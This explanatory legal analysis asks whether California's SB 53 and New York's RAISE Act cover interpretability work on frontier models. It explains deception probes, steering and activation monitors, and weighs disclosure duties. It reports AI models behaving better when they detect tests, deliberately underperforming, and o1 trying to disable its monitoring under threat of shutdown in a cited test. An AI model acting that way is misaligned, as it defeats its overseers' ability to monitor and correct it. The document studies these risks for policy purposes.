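# Whether US Frontier AI Transparency Laws Reach Interpretability Practices

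## What are the transparency laws, and what counts as an interpretability practice?

Frontier AI transparency laws are US state statutes that require the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage extreme risks, report on each new model at release, and notify the state of serious incidents. California enacted the first, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Interpretability is the study of how an AI model works internally, including what information it holds at a given moment and which steps lead to its answer. The word appears in neither statute, but both govern how a developer assesses and controls certain dangers from its models, and a developer can use interpretability to do either. Whether the statutes' duties extend to that work depends partly on the legal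 text and partly on what the developer uses its findings for.

### Looking inside a model

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for calculating with them. SB 53, which AGORA's online archive of AI legislation reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Both laws use the term in provisions about protecting weights from theft and tampering, not about studying them.

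Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. When a user sends a message, the model breaks the text into short pieces, turns each piece into a list of numbers (often several thousand), and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, each of which changes the numbers. These intermediate numbers are the activations, and they differ for every input. The weights and activations together are the model's internals. The output is the final result, whether text, an image or a command to another program.

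Behavioural testing uses only a model's inputs and outputs. To find out whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester might write several hundred requests, some direct and some disguised, and count the refusals. This measures what the model does, which is what people mostly care about. However, the tester can try only a small fraction of the inputs that users will send. A model that detects signs of a test may also behave better during it than afterwards, and its answers alone would not reveal this. Evidence from the model's internals can help with both problems, though it can also be wrong in its own ways.

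An interpretability practice is any use of a model's internals to learn what the model represents or why it acts as it does. Probing, steering and feature analysis are common examples.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property. To detect deception, for example, researchers might collect a thousand statements that the model made honestly and a thousand that it made under instructions to mislead, record the activations at one layer for each, and fit a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum, w · a + b, where a is the list of activations and fitting sets the list of coefficients w and the constant b. Any score above a chosen cut-off counts as deception. The researchers then test the probe on conversations that weren't used to fit it. High accuracy there shows that the activations contain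 information about honesty, but not that the model uses it, and a probe fitted to scripted lies may miss other kinds.

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs. Researchers might subtract the average activations on deceptive statements from the average on honest ones to get a direction v, then replace the activations a with a + αv and vary α. If the model becomes more candid as α rises and more evasive as it falls, the direction has a causal influence on behaviour, which a probe alone cannot establish. A developer could use the same method on models that recognise tests, by suppressing the direction associated with "this is a test" and checking whether the model still behaves well. Too large a change produces gibberish, so a bad result under steering may come from the intervention itself.

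With a probe, researchers must decide beforehand what to look for. Feature analysis is more open-ended. A single activation number seldom corresponds to one idea, so researchers train a second, smaller network to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

For any input, nearly all the coefficients f are zero. Each dictionary entry d is a feature, and researchers name it by looking at the texts on which its coefficient is highest. One feature might be active on passages in French and another on code with a security hole. If the security-hole feature becomes active while the model writes an apparently harmless program, a reviewer has reason to reread that program. The names are human guesses. The sum also only approximates the original activations, so part of the computation always remains unexplained.

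Chain-of-thought monitoring is a borderline case. Many models write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, and a person or a second model can read it for signs of trouble. Because this reasoning is output text, reading it requires no access to weights or activations, and it is strictly behavioural evidence. But people read it to learn why the model acts as it does, which is the purpose of interpretability, and a developer can withhold it from users and outside testers, to whom it then looks like part of the model's interior. The written reasoning is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the answer, since a model can justify a choice that it reached on other grounds. The distinction between written reasoning and internal computation also matters in law, because a developer that promises to monitor its model's reasoning has not promised to examine the model's activations.

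### Research, assessment and monitoring

The same probe can serve different purposes. In research, a team trains the deception probe to learn how models represent honesty and perhaps publishes a paper, but no product decision depends on the result.

A developer can use the probe as evidence in a safety assessment. Before release, it runs the probe while the model answers questions about dangerous pathogens. Poor answers might mean that the model lacks the information or that it is withholding it. If the probe finds no sign of deception, the developer may conclude that the model lacks the information and count this among its reasons for releasing it. The safety case then depends partly on the probe's accuracy.

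In monitoring, the developer runs the probe on a model while it is in use, either by customers or inside the company. Software computes the score during each conversation and alerts a person or halts the model when the score crosses the cut-off. The probe is a safeguard in this setting, so its failure could allow harm.

The two statutes impose duties concerning assessments, safeguards and incidents, and do not list techniques. A finding from a probe can therefore be outside the law at first and become covered as soon as the developer begins to rely on it for a release decision, even though the probe has not changed.

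### How the two laws came about

SB 53 is the narrower successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Newsom then convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations, with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. *California's SB 53*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped, including annual independent audits, the ability to shut a model down completely, and requirements to disclose testing. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

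New York similarly narrowed its law after it was first signed. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The original was considerably stricter. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison by the law firm Cooley, it required large developers to detail their testing procedures and hire an independent auditor every year, and it prohibited them from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The rewritten version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops the audit requirement and the prohibition, and replaces the safety protocol with a framework modelled on California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

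Lawmakers in both states moved away from telling developers what to test and how to prove it. A law with detailed testing rules would have been the natural place for a rule on interpretability.

### Who the laws cover

The thresholds are now the same in both states. A frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data, general-purpose output and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so, as Cooley points out, further training can bring an existing model over the threshold. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

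New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic research on AI. The duties in both laws fall on whoever trains the model, so an outside laboratory that runs probes on a company's model has no duties under either act unless it has trained a frontier model itself.

Most of the duties also depend on the idea of catastrophic risk, which the two laws define in the same words. It is a risk, both foreseeable and material, that a developer will contribute materially to grave harm by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The harm must be death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in lost or damaged property, and it must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

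- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the statutory text, a catastrophic risk must involve both the specified scale of harm and a specified kind of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum puts both requirements in a single list of alternatives, which makes the definition look much wider than it is. A model that evades its developer's control poses no catastrophic risk if harm on that scale is not foreseeable. Both laws also exclude risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the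 model did not materially contribute to the harm.

This definition excludes much interpretability work. A study of why a model gives worse medical advice to some patients than to others will rarely have anything to do with catastrophic risk, while a study of whether a model conceals its aims from its overseers bears directly on evasion of control.

### The four outputs

Each law requires four kinds of document. A developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out its technical and organisational protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. A transparency report accompanies a release, and the developer may include it in a system card, the longer document on capabilities, tests and safeguards that companies publish with a new model. The developer must also confidentially send the state reports of critical safety incidents, which the laws define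 narrowly, and periodic summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

| Output | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments | At or before release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
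| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery in California and 72 hours in New York; within 24 hours in both where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state or, in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state |

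When a developer below the revenue threshold releases a model, its transparency report need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. None of this concerns the model's internals. So, except for incident reports, whether the laws reach interpretability practices is mostly a question about large developers.

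Both laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model used only inside the company therefore needs no transparency report, however capable it is, though the internal-use summary covers part of that gap.

The confidential documents go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* identifies the new office as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must also register with New York by 1 January 2027, which California does not require.

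Federal policy funds interpretability research, which the 2025 AI Action Plan names as a priority. But the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, as the think tank Third Way notes. Illinois has gone further than California and New York with SB 315, which adds independent audits to similar duties and takes effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

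### Required, covered if used, or voluntary

Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that California's SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk-management practices and disclose the evidence behind them because they hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies gain some power to check the developers' claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Brookings adds that much of the California law codifies what major companies already claim to do. Under this approach, a developer's choice of method determines much of what the law covers.

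Any given practice therefore falls into one of three categories. It is *required* if the law demands the practice or its disclosure, whatever the developer prefers. It is *covered if used* if the developer can choose not to use it but takes on duties by relying on it, such as describing it accurately or continuing to do it. Similarly, a bakery doesn't have to use nuts, but it must list them on the label if it does. A practice is *voluntary* if the law leaves both the practice and its disclosure to the developer.

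A plain yes or no would misstate whether the laws reach interpretability. The statutes do not use the word, and neither requires a company to examine its model's activations. But a company that uses a probe to decide whether to release a model may not describe that probe however it likes.

A large developer can skip interpretability work and rely entirely on behavioural tests without breaching the laws. If another large developer with an equally capable model commits in its framework to running a deception probe before every release, and cites the result when it releases a model, the probe becomes part of a framework it must follow and an assessment it must summarise. A developer that has trained a model above the compute threshold but has revenue of $200 million needs no framework or summary of its risk assessments, however good its interpretability team is. Unless an incident occurs, it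 can keep everything the team learns to itself.

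## Does California's SB 53 require developers to disclose work on model internals?

SB 53 does not require developers to study their models' internals, and none of its provisions singles out such work for disclosure. A large developer must still publish something about this work in some circumstances, mainly when it uses the work in a risk assessment under its own framework or when that framework names the work as a safeguard. The act lists topics to disclose but doesn't specify the level of detail, so it is harder to determine how much the developer must publish.

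The relevant provisions are all in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which Public.Law reproduces online. Subdivisions (a) and (b) cover the frontier AI framework, (c) covers the transparency report, and (d) covers the internal-use summary. Subdivision (e) prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, and (f) permits redactions.

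### What the framework must describe

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. Interpretability work could come under five of them.

Paragraph (2) concerns the thresholds a developer uses to identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer can usually test for a capability from a model's outputs alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report of Newsom's expert group, quotes one of Google's thresholds: a model that helps attackers enough to make high-impact cyberattacks about ten times cheaper. A tester could give the model hacking exercises and estimate how much it would reduce attackers' costs. If the model might be failing on purpose, a deception probe could help the developer judge whether it had crossed the threshold. But paragraph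 (2) only requires the developer to describe its approach, which could rely on the exercises alone.

Paragraph (3) covers mitigations a developer applies based on those assessments. A monitor that reads activations and halts a conversation about nerve agents is a mitigation in the ordinary sense of the word, as is a filter that reads only text. A precaution for a model below every threshold fits the paragraph less well because no assessment prompted it.

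Under paragraph (4), the framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. The act does not define "extensively". Reviewers may look at probe results, but the developer can describe the review without mentioning them, by saying who conducts it and what they decide. Paragraph (5) covers the use of third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. A developer would have an approach to describe whether it lets an outside laboratory run probes on its model or gives outsiders only chat access.

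Paragraph (10) comes closest to the concerns of interpretability researchers. It covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". For example, a coding agent might switch off the logging of its own actions. Evidence from activations would be especially useful if the agent did this skilfully, because its outputs might show little trace of it. Bommasani and colleagues use the same phrase in discussing tests where models deceived their developers. In one test, testers gave OpenAI's o1 model information suggesting that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it acted on its goal. It tried to deactivate the monitoring in 5% of cases. However, the testers learned this from the model's behaviour, and a developer can address paragraph (10) without mentioning activations, by describing restricted permissions,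 isolated computers and human review.

The other five topics are external standards (which might one day specify methods), framework updates, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and internal governance.

### What the transparency report must summarise

When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and the "other steps" it took to fulfil the framework's requirements for that model.

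The act covers only assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, so what a developer writes in its framework affects what it must report later. Suppose one company promises to assess the risk of sabotage using all relevant evidence. If it runs a deception probe for that purpose, the probe is part of an assessment under the framework, and the summary should cover it. Another company's framework lists only three behavioural tests. If its researchers also run a probe, the company can argue that they did so outside the framework and that it need not summarise the probe. The vaguer promise therefore brings more interpretability work into the report. The second company's argument would be weaker if the people who approved the release relied on the probe, since the framework must also describe how they review the evidence.

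The act lists assessments and results separately, so a company can't write only "we found the risk to be low". It must also say something about how it assessed the risk. That summary can be short, and a fair one might leave out the probe if it was one of forty pieces of evidence and was consistent with the rest. But if the other evidence was ambiguous and the company relied on the probe to reach its conclusion, leaving it out would omit the main reason for that conclusion.

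The "other steps" include only those that the framework requires. A developer that runs a probe on every new model must report doing so if its framework requires the probe, but can otherwise leave it out of this part of the report.

### What the rest of the act contains

The rest of the act does not specify the missing methods either. The words "interpretability", "activations" and "testing" do not appear in AGORA's copy of the full text. The act addresses the security of model weights only in the framework topic on cybersecurity and in two definitions of a critical safety incident, one for incident reports and one for whistleblower protections.

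SB 53 has no term for what happens inside a model. It often uses the word "internal", but always about the company, as in internal use, internal governance and internal research.

SB 53 does not prescribe behavioural testing either. It comes closest to describing a test in its incident definitions, which exclude deception a model shows during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exception protects developers who run such evaluations but does not require anyone to run them.

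### How much detail is enough?

On any plausible reading, the developer chooses its own methods. The dispute is over how much it must reveal about them.

The case for a broad reading begins with the act's definition of a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Section 22757.12 requires the developer to publish its framework, which on this reading includes its technical protocols. A written procedure for running a deception probe before each release would belong in the published document because it is a documented technical protocol for assessing risk.

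Other parts of the act support this reading. It directs courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes. In their findings, the legislators called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and wrote that public trust would benefit from more information as companies research the effects of their own technology. The clause on oversight mechanisms also supports this reading, because a company that says it manages the risk of a model evading its monitors, but not how it would notice, tells its readers very little.

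A narrow reading relies on the words "describes how" and "approaches". On this reading, a developer can write that it uses several kinds of evidence to detect deception without detailing its methods. The transparency report needs only summaries, and the act states that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these reports. Even if leading companies began to publish the error rates of their probes, others could decline to. That provision applies only to transparency reports, however, and does not indicate how much detail the framework needs.

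Courts can use liberal construction to settle a doubt about a word, such as whether "mitigations" includes a monitor that reads activations, but can much less easily use it to create a duty that the text does not express. Constitutional limits on compelled speech are another reason for caution. Bommasani and colleagues explain that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if it concerns "purely factual and uncontroversial" information and is not unduly burdensome. Whether a company ran a probe and how often the probe erred on test data are matters of fact, but what the probe's score shows about a model's honesty is open to interpretation, and a court might not want to require a company to publish a particular view of it.

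### What the Legislature removed

The bill's history favours the narrow reading. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill twice in 2025, both times under the title *SB 53*. The analysis for the 16 July hearing sets out the text of 8 July. The analysis for the 11 September hearing sets out a later version that matches the enacted act on the points below.

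| Subject | Bill of 8 July 2025 | Enacted act |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail in the framework | Describe each topic "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Methods of assessment | Describe the testing procedures | Describe the approach to defining and assessing thresholds |
| Reproducibility | State how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No provision |
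| Outside evaluators | Publish their results, the time and extent of their access, their independence and any constraints on them | Summarise the extent of their involvement |
| Weaknesses of the evidence | If release would pose a catastrophic risk, publish any limitations in the assessments behind the decision | No provision |
| Assessments of internal use | Publish on the company's website | Send a summary to the state in confidence |

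Under the July wording, a developer that relied on a deception probe would have had to explain its procedure in detail and address reproducibility. Outsiders cannot reproduce a probe's result without the model's activations, so a company that withheld them would have had to admit that nobody else could repeat the test. In the most serious cases, it would also have had to publish the weaknesses of the evidence, for example that researchers had trained the probe on scripted lies and did not know how well it detected other lies.

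The July bill also weakens the argument from the definition. It called the framework a "safety and security protocol" but defined it in almost exactly the same words. It also required "specific detail", a requirement the Legislature removed while keeping the definition. If "technical and organizational protocols" had been enough to require a full account of each procedure, the July bill would have had little need to ask for "specific detail" as well.

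The committee's September analysis attributes the narrowing of the bill to its opponents' concerns, and the Legislature had no evident objection to interpretability in particular. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, which still opposed the bill unless it was amended, wrote that they appreciated the changes to the framework's level of detail and to the transparency reports. Anthropic, which supported the bill, contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's effort. Committee staff also described the bill more modestly over time. In July they expected a "holistic" transparency framework that would give insight into developers' processes, and in September they expected one that would give "some insight".

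Even the stricter July bill did not require developers to use particular methods. The staff wrote in both analyses that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. By writing "whether", the staff allowed that a company might have to report doing very little.

One passage in the September analysis supports the broad reading. The staff wrote that a framework must disclose the measures the developer uses to mitigate catastrophic risks and how it evaluates their effectiveness. On that reading, a company whose main safeguard is a monitor on activations could not simply write that it has safeguards. Committee analyses are not law, but California courts may consult them when a statute is ambiguous. The evidence suggests that a developer must name the main kinds of assessment and safeguard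 it relies on, but need not explain how they work.

### What the governor's experts recommended

The legislators cited the California Report in their findings, so it is a reasonable guide to the act's purposes, although it takes no position on any particular bill. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote the report, wanted developers to disclose more about their safety practices and pre-release tests. They cited an index on which major developers averaged 31% in 2024 for transparency about how they reduce risks. They also wanted clarity about the "time and depth" of outside evaluators' access. The July bill would have provided this, but the enacted act does not.

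They also gave a reason not to write methods into law. They wrote that techniques for evaluating models were "nascent and ad hoc" and lacked the rigour of those in older fields. The same reason would apply to a legal requirement to use probes.

Two other passages are more directly relevant to interpretability. The experts warned that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, and considered a better understanding of the technology critical to reducing the resulting risks. They also observed that open weights allow the "deeper inspection" that some safety research needs. Both points are good reasons to study models' internals, but the experts did not go on to recommend that developers disclose such studies.

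A third passage reads, "Oversight is critical for external outputs as well as internal testing and safety controls". "Internal" evidently means inside the company rather than inside the model, because the next sentence is about policies that govern internal deployment. The committee quoted the passage to support requiring developers to send the state summaries of their internal-use assessments.

### One deception probe, four uses

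Suppose a large frontier developer has built a deception probe that detects 90% of scripted lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest statements in conversations not used to train it. The company's duties under SB 53 depend on what it does with the probe, not on how well the probe works.

| Use of the probe | What the company must publish | What it must send to the state in confidence | What it may leave unsaid |
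|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished research | Nothing | Nothing | Everything, including the probe's existence |
| Evidence in a risk assessment before release | Summaries of the assessment, its results and any third-party involvement | Nothing, unless the probe also informs an assessment of internal use | Training data, cut-off and error rates; probably the probe itself, if it made little difference |
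| Safeguard named in the framework | The framework that names it, and a summary in the transparency report of the steps taken to fulfil that commitment | Nothing, with the same exception | How the probe works and how often it fails, unless the framework promises this |
| Monitor for internal use only | Its general approach to the risks of internal use, in the framework | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The probe's design and individual alerts; probably the probe itself, if the assessment did not depend on it |

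SB 53 leaves research on model internals voluntary. The experts' report discussed how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking, and the committee presented the act as a way to prevent similar concealment. Yet unpublished research, the closest equivalent to what those companies hid, is what the act covers least. If the company's researchers find that the probe's score rises whenever the model reports its own test results, but never tell the people who assess risk, the company has nothing to summarise. If somebody brings the finding to a release review, there is a good argument that the summary should mention it even if the reviewers dismiss it, because they have considered it as part of an assessment.

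SB 53 covers the probe if the company uses it as evidence before release. Suppose the company cites a clean probe result to show that its model isn't deliberately giving poor answers about pathogens. On a broad reading, its transparency report should explain that it examined the model's activations for signs of deliberate failure and found none, while on a narrow reading, the report could say that the company checked for deliberate failure without saying how. Readers of the shorter statement wouldn't know whether the company had looked at activations or only asked the model. Neither version would include the fact that the probe misses one scripted lie in ten, which readers would need to judge how reliable the result is.

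Suppose a company's framework states that a probe reads the model's activations during every conversation about dangerous pathogens. SB 53 requires the company to comply with its framework, so it must run the probe for as long as that sentence remains. It may remove the sentence, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The act does not define "material". Replacing the probe with a more accurate one would probably not qualify, but replacing it with a filter that reads only text might, because the company would no longer be using the model's internals. If the company had written "automated monitoring" instead, it could have made either change without revising the framework. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer the vaguer phrase, even if its researchers would be glad to explain the probe.

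**Internal monitoring.** Suppose the company uses an unreleased model to write code and runs the probe to catch sabotage. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report because it hasn't deployed the model. If it assesses catastrophic risk from this use, it must send a summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which must allow only staff who need the information to see it. The summary is also exempt from the state's public records law. Alerts from the probe are not in themselves an assessment, but they become part of one when the company uses them to judge the risk.

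The text of SB 53 does not settle whether a company that releases a model after using it internally must publish a summary of the internal-use assessment it sent to the state in confidence. Taken literally, the text requires this, because the transparency report must summarise assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" under the framework, with no exception for assessments of internal use. But according to the September analysis, the amendments removed risk assessments of models in internal use from public disclosure. That supports keeping the earlier assessment confidential, at least where it concerns only the company's own use of the model.

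### What a developer may redact

A developer may redact a framework or transparency report where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Several details of a deception probe could qualify for redaction. Its training data may be a trade secret. The layer it reads and its cut-off score could help an attacker find prompts that get past it, which would be a matter of cybersecurity or public safety. Redacting the fact that the company uses a probe would be harder to justify. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and they distinguish general information about risks from details of specific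 vulnerabilities. By that standard, the company could report that its probe misses one scripted lie in ten and withhold the examples it misses.

The trade associations argued that the bill should exempt confidential information from disclosure entirely, instead of requiring developers to justify each redaction. SB 53 requires the company to keep the unredacted information but gives no state office an express right to ask for it. The committee noted that SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies.

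The redaction rule applies only to documents that a developer publishes, so it does not cover the confidential summary of internal-use assessments. This makes little practical difference, because the developer writes that summary and can leave out technical detail. It can do the same in its public documents wherever the act does not require the detail. A developer that redacts a paragraph about its probe must explain why and keep the original for five years, but neither duty applies if it never writes the paragraph.

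## Could New York's RAISE Act or technical standards extend the duties to model internals?

Without a new statute, New York can require more disclosure about model internals than California can. Its amended RAISE Act requires developers to give more detail about their methods, and a state office can require still more through rulemaking. Technical standards could also extend disclosure, since both states require developers to describe how they incorporate such standards. For now they add little, because none of the leading standards treats inspecting a model's internals as established practice.

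### How New York's wording differs from California's

The New York State Senate's text of the amended act lists the same ten framework topics as SB 53, mostly in the same words. The main difference is in the introductory sentence, where California's framework describes how a developer "approaches" each topic and New York's describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it.

California requires a company to describe its approach, which can be a general policy, while New York requires it to describe how it handles something, which more naturally means what it does. Suppose a company uses both behavioural tests and a deception probe to find out whether a model is hiding a dangerous capability, and treats the capability as present if either gives a warning. In California, it could argue that "we combine several kinds of evidence" describes its approach. In New York, the same sentence would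 leave out which evidence the company collects and what it does when the results conflict. A detailed description would mention the probe and explain that a warning from either the probe or the tests is enough for the company to treat the capability as present.

The act does not define "in detail", so companies can still dispute how much detail it requires. The duty to disclose error rates is less clear than the duty to disclose the probe's role in the decision. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, so it would not normally contain test results for any one of them. But it must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its mitigations. If the company accepts a monitor on activations only when it catches at least 90% of test cases, that threshold is part of the review, and there is a good argument that the framework should state it. The company could redact details such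 as the layer the monitor reads, on the same grounds as in California.

The additional detail does not require anyone to look inside a model. A company that uses only behavioural tests would only have to describe them more fully.

| Subject | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
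| Large developer's transparency report | Summaries of assessments, results, third-party involvement and other steps under the framework | The same |
| Exceeding industry best practice in that report | "Encouraged, but not required" | No provision |
| Instruction to courts | Construe the act liberally | No provision |
| Additional disclosure duties | Only the Legislature can add them | A state office may consider them |

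The phrase "in detail" applies only to the framework, and New York still requires only summaries in the transparency report. New York has no equivalent of California's clause encouraging disclosure in line with best practice, so a developer there cannot cite that clause to show that further disclosure is optional. But the omission does not create a duty to disclose more.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the frameworks that the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require as "identical". On that view, a company could publish its Californian framework in New York unchanged. Governor Hochul gave this view some support in her December 2025 announcement, in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, when she welcomed a "unified benchmark" across the two states. But in the same announcement, Assemblymember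 Alex Bores said that the New York law went beyond SB 53 in significant ways and would lead to greater disclosure. Neither Hochul nor Bores mentioned the phrase "in detail".

The text is better evidence than either statement. New York's drafters copied most of SB 53's framework provision, so their changes to the opening sentence look deliberate. They also restored something close to "in specific detail", the phrase California's Legislature had removed from its own bill a few months earlier. In their findings, which the New York State Senate (2026) published with the bill, the drafters objected that not all developers provide "consistent and sufficient" information. A court that gave the two provisions the same meaning would have to give the added words no effect, which courts generally try to avoid.

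A company that operates in both states will probably write one framework. If that framework follows New York's wording, readers in California will also benefit from the additional detail.

### What the June 2025 bill asked for

The original bill, S6953-B, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was more direct about testing. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that developers had to describe procedures for testing, among other things, whether someone could misuse the model, modify it, or use it to create another frontier model, and whether the model might evade the control of its developer or user. Each developer's safety protocol also had to state its requirements specifically enough for a reader to readily determine whether the developer had followed them.

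These provisions would have covered a deception probe if a company used it to test for evasion of control. A statement such as "We look for signs of deception" would have been too vague, because nobody could readily determine whether the company had done it. A more specific statement, such as "We run the probe on 2,000 test conversations and delay release if it flags more than 1%," would have given readers something definite to check.

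The bill also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. For a probe, this would mean recording its coefficients, the layer it reads, its cut-off score and the test conversations. A third party would still need the model's activations to repeat the test, which the record-keeping duty did not require developers to provide. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, developers also had to keep documentation of their protocols for five years and make unredacted versions available to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

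The original bill covered developers based on their spending instead of their revenue. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) explains that the bill applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such models. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model with the help of a larger one. A company with high computing costs but little revenue would therefore have had to describe its tests in detail under the original bill, but it needs no framework under the final act's revenue threshold.

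Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The replacement bill repealed the earlier statutory article in full and dropped the duty to describe testing procedures, the duty to keep replicable records, and the officials' right to unredacted protocols. It completed its passage on 11 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Mondaq article on the earlier text presents the testing duty as part of the law that will apply in 2027, but the final act does not contain it.

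This history limits how much "in detail" can mean. A developer would argue that the legislature cannot have deleted an express duty to describe testing procedures and then reimposed it through two general words. But the final act still requires a detailed description of how the developer assesses whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and a developer that does this by testing can hardly comply without describing the tests. The most plausible reading is that a framework should identify the main kinds of test, including any that use model internals, and explain how the results affect decisions, but need not contain a procedure that an outsider could replicate.

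### What New York's regulator could add

Section 1429 of the amended act lets DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". The office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. The section's examples include information about the aftermath of critical safety incidents and the transmission of frameworks to the office, but the section does not limit the office to them.

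The section is more naturally read as allowing the office to impose the additional requirements, and Morrison Foerster read it that way. The word "consider" leaves some doubt, but the section is titled "Rulemaking authority", and an office does not need a statute's permission just to think about a rule.

DIGIT could use its implementing power to define "in detail". For example, a rule might require a detailed description to identify each kind of evidence a developer relies on to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. Such a rule would settle the dispute over the company that combines behavioural tests with a deception probe, because its framework would have to mention both.

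DIGIT could go further by using its power to add requirements. For example, it could make large developers publish a short form with each new model, stating whether any catastrophic-risk assessment used the model's weights or activations, which conclusions depended on that evidence, and how often the method had been wrong on test data. A company could still use only behavioural tests, but it would have to disclose that it had not looked inside its model. Neither state currently requires that disclosure.

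A rule ordering companies to run probes would be much harder to justify. The examples in section 1429 all concern information, and no other provision of the act that DIGIT could implement requires a particular test. Requiring an examination of model internals would probably take new legislation. New York lawmakers have already proposed another bill that would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

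New York's courts also limit how much policy an agency can make. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's rules on smoking in public places because the council had made choices that belonged to the legislature. If DIGIT required replicable records of every test, a developer could argue that the office was restoring what the legislature had deleted in March 2026. The office would have a stronger defence than the health council had, because the legislature has expressly authorised it to consider new disclosure requirements, while the council relied on a general power to protect public health. Requiring the short form would be safer, since it would be less burdensome and would not repeat a deleted provision.

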